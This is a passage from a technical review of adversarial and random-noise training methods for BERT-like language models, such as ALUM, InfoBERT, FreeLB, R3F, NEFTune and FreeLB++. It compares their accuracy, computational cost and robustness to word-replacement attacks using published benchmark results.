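The next method moved the shifts into pretraining. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, wanted to improve accuracy and robustness together, and suspected that unlabeled text would help to reconcile the two. In pretraining, BERT sees text with some tokens hidden and learns to predict them. ALUM adds a penalty on top of that task, or on top of the classification task in fine-tuning:

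$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,f_\theta(X)\big)\Big]$$

Here α is the weight of the penalty, not a step length. As in SMART, the penalty compares the model's output with and without the shift, and Liu and colleagues give a reason why this suits pretraining. The hidden word is often only one of several that would fit. If the original sentence had "film" and the model predicts "movie", an adversarial loss based on the label would push the model harder toward "film", although "movie" was a reasonable answer. The penalty on changes in output does not do this. Pretraining worked best with a heavy penalty, so Liu and colleagues set α to 10 there and to 1 in fine-tuning. They took the radius of 0.00001 and the single ascent step from SMART.

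Liu and colleagues left out SMART's proximal update, which takes a lot of computation in pretraining, and found that a simple schedule made it largely unnecessary. They trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and then with the adversarial penalty for another 500,000. An adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so they also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps to control for the extra computing time.

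| Pretraining | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

On SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, about half of ALUM's apparent gain in F1 (the overlap between the model's answer and the right one) comes from longer training alone. The other half remains after controlling for that training. For RoBERTa, a further 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised the MNLI score only from 90.2 to 90.3 percent, while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9 percent. This comparison is stronger evidence for the adversarial penalty than FreeLB's leaderboard scores are, because it separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra data and training.

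The robustness results are harder to apply to fine-tuning because the models in the main comparisons had adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report gains on ANLI, on adversarial question answering and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with wrong answers selected to fool models. On HellaSwag, accuracy was 40.3 percent for the BERT with additional ordinary training and 44.0 percent for ALUM. These test items are difficult, but they were not made by slightly editing text the model had classified correctly. Liu and colleagues open their paper with TextFooler, an attack that does make such edits and had cut a BERT model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6 to 6.8 percent, but they did not run it on their own models.

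### InfoBERT

In *InfoBERT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly target word replacement. They define an adversarial text as one in which every word's embedding lies within ε of the original word's, and the model's answer changes even though the correct answer does not. They justify this definition by arguing that most word-level attacks already limit the distance between a replacement and the original word in a semantic space. However, TextFooler measures that distance with separate word vectors, and two words that are close there need not be close in BERT's own embedding table.

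InfoBERT relies on mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the amount by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. If B reveals which of two equally likely words someone used, I(A;B) is about 0.69. If B reveals nothing about the choice, it is zero. The full objective adds two terms to ordinary training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{label}}(\theta)+\beta n\sum_{i}I(X_i;T_i)-\alpha\sum_{k\in A}I(Z;T_k)$$

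Xᵢ is the i-th of n tokens, Tᵢ is its embedding, Z is the marker token's output vector, and A is a set of tokens the algorithm selects in each text. The first term is the usual classification loss. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Y;T), the information that all the embeddings, T, together carry about the label Y.

The second term, the information bottleneck, penalises embeddings for carrying more information about the exact word than the task requires, on the theory that attackers exploit the surplus. Taken literally, the term would do little, because an embedding always reveals its token unless two tokens share the same embedding. Wang and colleagues therefore treat each embedding as the centre of a probability distribution of fixed width. The penalty then depends mainly on the average squared distance between embeddings, so lowering it pulls them together until their distributions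 overlap. The classification loss counteracts this wherever the difference between two words matters for the label. Pulling embeddings together is at least the right direction for a defence against synonyms, although the penalty applies to all words, not specifically to synonyms.

Wang and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem that bounds the difference between I(Y;T) on ordinary and on adversarial text. The bound shrinks as I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) shrinks, but it also contains a constant that training does not reduce, and the rest of the bound grows with the number of possible embeddings. With three labels, as in MNLI, the difference cannot exceed about 1.1 anyway. The theorem therefore motivates the penalty but provides no useful guarantee for a particular model.

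The third term concerns "anchored" features, tokens that are informative but hard to exploit. InfoBERT finds them by ranking tokens by the length of the loss gradient with respect to each token's embedding. The tokens with the largest gradients are the easiest to attack, while those with the smallest, often punctuation and words like "the", barely affect the answer. For sentence pairs, InfoBERT keeps the tokens between the 50th and 90th percentiles. In one pair about two women at a card table, these included "Two", "playing" and "poker". A small extra network then estimates the mutual information between the kept tokens and Z, and training increases it so that the model's answer relies more on those tokens.

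Standard InfoBERT computes the gradient an attacker would use, but only to rank the tokens, and never trains on shifted embeddings. The adversarial version adds FreeLB with three steps and a radius of 0.2 or 0.3. Both versions leave accuracy on ordinary text nearly unchanged. On MNLI, BERT-large scored 86.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2 with standard InfoBERT, 86.9 with FreeLB, and 87.2 with InfoBERT and FreeLB together.

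Of the four original papers, only the InfoBERT paper includes a test on replaced words. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples each from MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset, and used TextFooler to alter them in attacks on an ordinary BERT and an ordinary RoBERTa. They then tested every model on the same altered texts, so this is a fixed adversarial test set. The table shows percent accuracy on the SNLI texts.

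| Tested model | Texts made against | Ordinary | InfoBERT | FreeLB | InfoBERT with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 0.0 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 19.4 | 42.5 | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 44.9 | 45.4 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 56.6 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 62.3 |

TextFooler built the texts in the first two rows to fool the model in the "Ordinary" column, so the large gains there partly reflect an advantage that any other model would have. A second ordinary BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed, would have shown how large that advantage is, but the comparison does not include one. In the last two rows, where the texts targeted none of the tested models, the gains are between 0.5 and 7.7 points, compared with between 22 and 51 in the first two. The smallest of these gains come from standard InfoBERT. The MNLI texts show much the same pattern.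 These results show some protection against word replacements aimed at another model, and FreeLB provides it more consistently than InfoBERT's own terms do. None of the four teams tested the harder case, in which an attacker searches for replacements against the defended model itself.

### Comparing accuracy and cost

Development-set scores for RoBERTa-large are available for FreeLB, SMART and ALUM. Different teams produced them, so small differences between columns mean little. The ALUM scores are for adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

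| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |

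Every score is at least as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB and SMART improve scores most on the two smallest datasets, where overfitting is worst, as one would expect from a good regulariser.

*RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) compared several methods on PubMedBERT, a BERT model for medical text, measuring F1 on six datasets of biomedical terms and relations. No method was consistently best. The one-step training of Miyato and colleagues came first in identifying disease names in one dataset and drug interactions in another, while PGD came first in identifying chemicals and genes. When Chen and colleagues shifted the embeddings in only a random half of the batches, the average scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. The more elaborate searches may therefore add little to accuracy on ordinary text. The experiment included no text attacks, where a better search might matter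 more.

The searches add computation. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, count a forward pass as 1 unit and a backward pass as 2. An ordinary update takes 3 units, and FreeLB or SMART with S ascent steps takes 3 + 3S, so one step doubles the computation and three steps quadruple it. FreeLB's published algorithm needs one fewer forward and backward pass than this formula gives, because it never uses the result of its last ascent step. Aghajanyan and colleagues' own method, R3F, reduces the computation to 4 units by replacing the ascent with random noise.

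Later researchers do not always agree on what the original methods were for. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) first cite FreeLB and SMART as examples of adversarial training used mainly for defence against attacks, but later describe them as aimed mainly at generalisation, which matches what the developers wrote. The table shows each method's design and its developers' evidence on robustness.

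| | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Label loss, averaged over K shifted points | Label loss, plus penalties on output changes under a shift and between updates | Label or hidden-word loss, plus a penalty on output changes under a shift | Label loss, plus information-bottleneck and anchored-feature terms |
| Perturbed layer | Token embeddings | Token embeddings | Token embeddings | None in the standard version; token embeddings with FreeLB |
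| Radius | 0.15 to 0.6 over the whole text (0.01 on WNLI) | 0.00001 per number | 0.00001 per number | 0.2 or 0.3 over the whole text, with FreeLB |
| Steps | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 | One gradient for ranking; 3 steps with FreeLB |
| Training stage | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Pretraining, fine-tuning or both | Fine-tuning |
| Cost relative to ordinary training | About 2 to 3 times | About 2 times, plus a forward pass for the proximal update | About 1.5 times per step, as measured in pretraining | Standard version takes a third to a half less time than FreeLB |
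| Robustness evidence | Loss increase inside the ball | ANLI | ANLI, adversarial question answering, HellaSwag | ANLI, adversarial question answering, TextFooler texts made against ordinary models |

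## The view that it regularises the model and does not defend it

On this view, embedding-space training raises accuracy because it reduces overfitting, much as dropout or more training data would. Miyato and colleagues held this view of their own method. If they were right, the gain can be explained without any resistance to attacks, and a higher GLUE score is no evidence that a model can cope with rewritten text. Supporters of this view point to ordinary explanations for the gain and to experiments in which random shifts to the embeddings worked as well as adversarial ones.

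### Why accuracy falls for images but rises for text

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary images but tends to raise the accuracy of BERT and similar models.

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy does not depend only on whether the data are images or text. In the early work by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on altered handwritten digits also improved accuracy on unaltered ones. Adversarial training on real text edits tends to lower accuracy, as it does with images. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a small BERT on two sets of film reviews. On the shorter reviews, accuracy was 85.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.6 percent with PGD on the embeddings, and between 83.6 and 84.6 percent with training on reviews with replaced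 words, depending on which attack chose the words. On the longer IMDB reviews, the order was the same but the differences were smaller.

Altinisik and colleagues suspect that the edited reviews often carry the wrong label. If an attack turns "riveting" into "baffling", the review may no longer be positive, but training still treats it as positive. A short shift of the embeddings avoids this problem. They limited theirs to 0.003, a fiftieth of the smallest radius that Zhu and colleagues used on the main GLUE tasks. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* by Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), the best shifts were 1 to 5 percent of the embeddings' length, and Miyato and colleagues' radius on IMDB comes to about 2 percent.

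Sizes in pixels and in embeddings are hard to compare, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It is also incomplete, because correct labels can explain why the training does no harm but not why it helps.

### Smoother functions and wider margins

A model that fits every quirk of its training texts has to change its output sharply between similar inputs. Penalising sharp changes should therefore reduce overfitting. Altinisik and colleagues work through the simplest case, a straight line y = θx fitted to noisy data, with a SMART-like penalty on how much the prediction changes when x shifts by δ:

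$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\Big[(\theta x_i-y_i)^2+\big(\theta(x_i+\delta)-\theta x_i\big)^2\Big]\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

The second term equals θ²δ², so this is ridge regression, a standard regulariser that predates attacks on neural networks. It makes the slope smaller than the one that best fits the training data. If the average of x² is 1 and δ is 0.1, the slope shrinks by about 1 percent. With a smaller slope, the model fits random errors in the data less closely, which helps most when data are scarce.

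With d inputs instead of one, the penalty becomes (θ·δ)². The worst shift of length ε gives ε²‖θ‖², and a random shift of the same length gives ε²‖θ‖²/d on average. Both penalise ‖θ‖² and differ only in strength, so in a linear model, random noise √d times longer would give the same average penalty as the adversary. Neural networks are not linear, but the example shows why random noise is the right control.

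Measurements on real models only partly support the smoothness explanation. As the previous section described, FreeLB reduced the typical loss increase inside the ball, but the sizes of the increases did not closely match the scores. Zhu and colleagues also compared the loss on unshifted texts that all three models classified correctly, and found a higher median after adversarial training than after ordinary training in five of six comparisons. In the most extreme case, PGD on CoLA, the median loss of 0.044 corresponds to a probability of about 96 percent for the correct label, against 99.95 percent for the ordinary model, yet the PGD model had the better score. A regulariser would be expected to lower confidence and improve accuracy in this way.

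A related explanation is that the training widens margins, which has been proved for one kind of model. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, trained networks to predict the next word. These networks score word i by multiplying its output embedding wᵢ by a vector h that summarises the preceding text. During training, an adversary shifts the correct word's embedding by up to ε to lower its score. The worst shift is exactly −εh/‖h‖, so the method needs no search and adds almost no computation.

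If word i still has the highest score in some context despite this shift, every other word's embedding must lie more than ε away from wᵢ. Otherwise, the adversary could move wᵢ onto a closer embedding, and word i could at best tie with that word. The training therefore pushes embeddings apart, which makes easily confused words easier to distinguish. At the time, this training gave the best single-model results on two standard datasets for next-word prediction.

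The proof also shows why wider margins may not help against synonyms. The separation applies to "film" and "movie" as much as to "good" and "bad". Wang, Gong and Liu used one table for input and output embeddings, so the words also move apart in the input space. Synonyms are then more likely to fall outside the ball of perturbations that training covers.

### FreeLB's larger batch

Zhu and colleagues attribute FreeLB's gain to its larger effective batch and to the possible √T reduction in generalisation error described in the previous section. They estimate T, the number of transformations, from the number of steps, the step length and the radius. With their settings, T is 2 on MNLI and 3 on RTE.

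If the full reduction applied and the training error were close to zero, the test error would fall by 29 percent on MNLI and 42 percent on RTE. RoBERTa's test error actually fell by about 4 percent on MNLI (from 9.8 to 9.4 percent of examples) and 17 percent on RTE (from 14.4 to 11.9). These results do not contradict the theory, which gives only an upper limit and assumes a model whose answers do not change, but the theory does not predict the size of the gain.

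The larger batch also contains only near-copies of the same texts, with no new words or labels. PGD, which trains only on the final shift, achieved more than half of FreeLB's gain on RTE and CoLA. YOPO, a method from image recognition that also adds up gradients over several steps, reached 87.1 percent on RTE, compared with 88.1 for FreeLB, and was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on MRPC. The averaging may help, but most of the gain does not depend on it.

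### Rare words and better embeddings

A rare word's embedding depends heavily on the few training sentences that contain it. Adversarial shifts could help by supplying variations. Yasunaga and colleagues tested this idea on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They applied the one-step method of Miyato and colleagues to an LSTM tagger, and accuracy rose in all 27 languages. The average gain was 0.35 points in six languages with little training data and 0.20 points in the other 21.

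They then grouped the test words by how often each had appeared in training:

| Occurrences in training | English, ordinary | English, adversarial | French, ordinary | French, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.25 | 92.01 | 87.64 | 87.92 |
| 1–10 | 95.36 | 95.52 | 94.05 | 94.88 |
| 10–100 | 96.03 | 96.10 | 94.03 | 94.03 |
| Over 100 | 98.19 | 98.23 | 98.43 | 98.50 |

Rare words gained most in percentage terms in both languages, while words the model had never seen gained little or nothing. But the counts are small. The gain on rare words is about seven words in French and 12 in English. In English, the much smaller percentage gain on common words is roughly 40 words.

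Yasunaga and colleagues also checked whether adversarial training moved words with the same part of speech closer together in the embedding space. The average cosine similarity between such words was 0.422 after ordinary training and 0.424 after adversarial training. Larger shifts raised it to 0.436. But the shift that gave the best embeddings by this measure was ten times as long as the one that gave the best tagging, so better embeddings cannot be the whole explanation.

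The learning curves fit the simpler explanation that adversarial training regularises the model. On Romanian, which had little training data, the ordinary model's loss on held-out text began to rise after about 1,000 iterations, even with dropout. With adversarial training, the loss kept falling until about 2,500 iterations.

### Drift from pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues call this representational collapse and measure it by testing a model on tasks it was not fine-tuned for. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the film-review task SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. If the linear layers do well, the frozen model has kept generally useful features.

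Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six tasks. SMART did better, and the best results came from variants of Aghajanyan and colleagues' own method, which uses random rather than adversarial noise. In another test, they fine-tuned one model on several tasks in turn and repeatedly checked its performance on the first. That performance again fell more with ordinary fine-tuning than with their method.

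This explanation predicts large gains on small datasets, which fits earlier results. It also fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that SMART's limit on changes between updates, used without shifted embeddings, gave nearly all of the method's gain on RTE. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) directly penalises drift from the pretrained representations, which also improves fine-tuning and the results of the frozen-model test. However, the same paper cites evidence that resetting a model's top layers before fine-tuning can improve accuracy, so keeping everything in place is not always best.

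### More specialised neurons

Altinisik and colleagues examined the network's neurons to find out whether the gain reflected real learning or memorisation. They fine-tuned new models on part-of-speech tagging for this test, because the same word can appear in both positive and negative reviews. For each part of speech, they found the five neurons most closely associated with it and listed the words that activated those neurons most. They then counted how many of those words had that part of speech.

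For adjectives, 2 of 15 words matched after ordinary fine-tuning and 6 of 10 after PGD. Across the eight categories that Altinisik and colleagues list, 33 of 71 words (46 percent) matched after ordinary fine-tuning and 48 of 73 (66 percent) after PGD. They conclude that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons and that these explain the better accuracy.

The evidence that shifting the embeddings makes neurons specialise is thin. The pattern reverses for past-tense verbs, where the match fell from 5 of 5 words to none, and for adverbs, where it fell from 9 of 10 to 6 of 10. A linear model predicting the tags from only the ten top-ranked neurons scored 34.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.3 percent after PGD. It scored highest, at 38.6 percent, after a version that penalised changes in output, as SMART does. But on IMDB the same kind of training gave slightly lower accuracy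 than ordinary fine-tuning, so specialised neurons do not reliably go with higher accuracy. Even a consistent pattern would not explain why the shifts have this effect.

### Random noise in place of the worst case

If the gain comes from ordinary regularisation, a model should not need worst-case shifts to obtain it. In early controls, however, Miyato and colleagues and Sato and colleagues both found that random noise reduced errors less than adversarial shifts of the same length. Two later methods used random noise under more favourable conditions.

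R3F, the method of Aghajanyan and colleagues, is SMART's shift penalty without the search:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell_s\big(f_\theta(X),\,f_\theta(X+z)\big)$$

Here ℓₛ is the symmetric divergence that SMART uses, and z is random noise whose entries come from a normal or uniform distribution of scale 0.00001. A variant called R4F also limits how much the final classification layer can amplify a change in its input.

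Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F matches or beats FreeLB and SMART on most GLUE tasks. Their main comparison favours R3F because it compares the best of ten R3F runs with published FreeLB scores that are medians of five. The table instead uses medians throughout, all for RoBERTa-large. Its column for ordinary fine-tuning includes longer training and a correction to the optimiser.

| Task | Ordinary, improved | FreeLB | R3F |
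|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

R3F and FreeLB score within 0.6 points of each other on every task. On the two large datasets, MNLI and SST-2, careful ordinary fine-tuning does as well as FreeLB. SMART's published score on RTE is higher than that of the best R3F run, 92.0 against 88.5, but SMART also limits how much the model changes between updates, which R3F does not do.

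Random noise also helped on tasks where adversarial steps would take a lot of computation. Adding R3F to BART, a text-generating model, raised a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts, but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles.

The noise itself may not have produced these gains, because 0.00001 is a very small disturbance. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained with dropout. If the two passes through the network switch off different units, the penalty also discourages the model from changing its answer when different units are active, which is probably a much larger effect. Neither effect requires an adversary. A run with the noise set to zero would separate the two.

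The other method is for chat models. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. Tom Goldstein, a co-author of FreeLB, helped develop the idea. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, NEFTune draws every entry of the noise between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

NEFTune's noise for the whole text has a norm of about α/√3 (2.9 for α = 5), however long the text is. The method has no penalty term and no extra pass through the network, so it adds almost no compute.

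Jain and colleagues measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, on the Alpaca instruction dataset, its win rate rose from 29.8 to 64.7 percent. On three other datasets, it rose by 7 to 10 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

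Longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, explain some but not all of the gain on Alpaca. With NEFTune, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters. Jain and colleagues asked an ordinary LLaMA-1 model for long and comprehensive answers, which raised its win rate from 32.4 to 48.0 percent, compared with 62.0 percent for NEFTune. Forcing the ordinary model to write answers as long as NEFTune's gave only 38.6 percent.

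They also compared NEFTune with FreeLB on LLaMA-1, using ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5 percent with FreeLB after tuning its settings, and 67.5 percent with NEFTune's random noise. The gap between FreeLB and NEFTune is about 32 of the 805 instructions. The result is only suggestive, because each method was run once and the judge was automatic, but it is the reverse of what Miyato and colleagues had found.

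The other measurements also look like regularisation. Compared with ordinarily fine-tuned models, NEFTune models had a higher loss on their training data, had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and reproduced less of the exact wording of the training answers. The win rate was 48.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 62.6 percent with NEFTune. It was still 61.1 percent when the embedding table was frozen during NEFTune training, so nearly all of the gain came from the rest of the network, which is further evidence against better embeddings as the main explanation. Jain and colleagues say they do not conclusively understand why the method works.

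They also tested whether the noise could have changed the content of the training texts. For 5,200 examples, they replaced every shifted embedding with the nearest one in the table. At the noise levels used for training, with α up to 15, this always recovered the original token, and some tokens first changed at α = 25. This supports the idea that labels stay correct, but other words may still lie within the noise radius. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, as in the smaller LLaMA models, a random shift typically moves an embedding toward any particular neighbour by only about a sixty-fourth of the shift's length. An adversarial shift of the same length could point directly at that neighbour.

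These results are consistent with the early controls, which compared random and adversarial shifts of equal length on LSTMs. At equal length, the adversarial shift has a much larger effect, as the linear example predicts. R3F and NEFTune show that random noise can give a similar or larger gain when researchers tune its size and use without matching it to an adversarial shift.

### Recent uses as a regulariser

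Researchers continue to use both kinds of shift mainly to improve accuracy. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) tried NEFTune on language models for clinical tasks and describes the noise as a possible regulariser. Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on medical text is another example, although the size of their largest gain, on relations between chemicals and proteins, is unclear because one table gives 3.9 points and another gives 2.2.

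Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used FreeLB in a competition on logical arguments. Their model had to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, however believable it sounds, while ignoring irrelevant premises. Adding FreeLB to one version of the system raised its combined score for accuracy and lack of bias from 45.0 to 57.5. A version without FreeLB, which instead penalised the model for answering differently when the same argument appeared in more complicated wording, also scored 57.5. Shaikh and colleagues chose that version because it needed less computation.

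The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because the test may have been small. The accuracies of 97.9 and 99.5 percent fit a test of 190 arguments, in which case FreeLB would have reduced errors from four to one. Still, the tie shows that these researchers regard the method as one of several interchangeable ways to keep a model's answers consistent.

### Why a gain in accuracy does not rule out protection

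Defenders of the training can accept all of this. If the accuracy gain has an ordinary explanation, it is no longer evidence that the training protects the model, but the training may still do so. In the linear example, regularisation and robustness are the same thing, because an attacker who shifts the input by ε can change the output by at most ε‖θ‖, and the penalty makes ‖θ‖ smaller.

Regularisation and robustness also occurred together in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with digits, and embedding-space training gave Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier some protection. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, PGD training on short reviews raised accuracy and made one word-replacement attack less successful, but it made TextFooler more successful. We can therefore infer little from an accuracy gain about what an attacker could do.

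The experiments with random noise leave the same gap. Aghajanyan and colleagues and Jain and colleagues showed that noise can replace worst-case perturbations for improving accuracy, but neither group attacked its models with edited text to test whether the same holds for robustness. It may not, because random noise mostly penalises a model's average sensitivity over all directions. A model could keep that penalty low and remain very sensitive in a few directions, which an attacker would look for.

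## The view that a larger search region gives real protection

Like an attacker who edits text, embedding-space training looks for changes that hurt the model, but only close to each text's embeddings. A wider search might find shifts as damaging as a real word replacement and train the model to resist them. Li and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2021 after running the same attacks against eleven defences. Their variant of FreeLB, which sets no limit on the size of the perturbation and takes many more steps, did best overall.

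### The same attacks against eleven defences

Developers had tested earlier defences against different attacks, with different lists of replacement words and different limits on how many words the attacker could change. This made their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues set four limits for every attack:

- The edited text must have a similarity score of at least 0.84 with the original.
- The attacker can choose from at most 50 replacements for each word.
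- The attacker can change at most 30 percent of the words in an AG News item and 10 percent in an IMDB review.
- The attacker can query the model at most 50 times per word of the text.

In an average AG News item of 44 words, the attacker can therefore change 13 words and make 2,200 queries. In an average IMDB review of 208 words, it can change 20 words and make 10,400 queries. Li and colleagues chose the limit of 50 replacements by experiment. Longer lists made the attacks more effective, but the gain beyond 50 words was minimal.

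They ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack separately against each defended model, using 1,000 randomly chosen test texts. The FreeLB and InfoBERT papers did not include this harder test. With 1,000 texts, chance alone can shift an accuracy near 50 percent by about 3 points.

The table shows percent accuracy for BERT with nine kinds of training. TA-VAT is related to FreeLB. "Attacked texts" means ordinary fine-tuning with successful attacks added to the training data. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's predictions over many altered copies of a text. SAFER replaces random words with synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words.

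| Training | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
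| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, the new variant, has the highest accuracy in five of the six attack columns, and no other method has higher clean accuracy. The exception is AG News under BERT-Attack, where it scores 41.8 percent and the original FreeLB scores 43.9. That difference could be chance, but the larger search clearly falls far short of the 20-point gain over FreeLB that it achieves under TextFooler. One reason may be that BERT-Attack's replacements are further from the original in meaning than TextFooler's synonyms. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because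 on IMDB the larger search raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 21.7 to 39.9 percent.

In Li and colleagues' results, FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 points on IMDB. These gains are far larger than chance would explain, so they do not match the paper's description of the original methods' robustness gains as "very insignificant". About two thirds of TextFooler's attacks on FreeLB-trained models still succeeded on each dataset.

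### How FreeLB++ enlarges the search

FreeLB++ removes the projection that pulls a shift back into the ball. It also takes more ascent steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step is now simply:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}$$

The search still has a limit. By the triangle inequality, a step of length α can lengthen the shift by at most α, and applying this t times gives:

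$$\|\delta_t\|_F\le\|\delta_{t-1}\|_F+\alpha\le\dots\le\|\delta_0\|_F+t\alpha$$

If the search starts from zero, Li and colleagues bound the shift by tα, the number of steps times the step length. A random start adds its own length to the bound. The shift reaches the bound only if every step points in the same direction. If each step were perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the shift would have length √t·α.

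For MNLI, Zhu and colleagues used two steps of length 0.1 and a radius of 0.2 in the original FreeLB. Two such steps from zero cannot go beyond that radius, so removing the projection alone would change little. Thirty steps of the same length could reach a distance of 3, or about 0.55 if they were all perpendicular, so the larger region comes from the additional steps.

They also make the method expensive. With 30 steps, training takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

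### The effect of the radius

To test the effect of size directly, Li and colleagues varied the radius. The clean accuracies suggest that they used AG News.

| Radius | PGD, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
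| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The last two rows are identical, presumably because no shift in these runs grew longer than 1. Li and colleagues conclude that a larger radius improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This is broadly true for PGD, with most of the gain coming between radii of 0.01 and 0.1. For FreeLB, a larger radius improved accuracy only under TextFooler. Accuracy under BERT-Attack was highest with the smallest radius, and clean accuracy was half a point lower at the largest radius than at the smallest.

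FreeLB without a limit also scores 45.8 percent under TextFooler here, but 51.5 percent in the main comparison, where it is called FreeLB++. The two experiments may have used different numbers of steps. Whatever the reason, the gap is 5.7 points, so we can't conclude much from small differences between rows.

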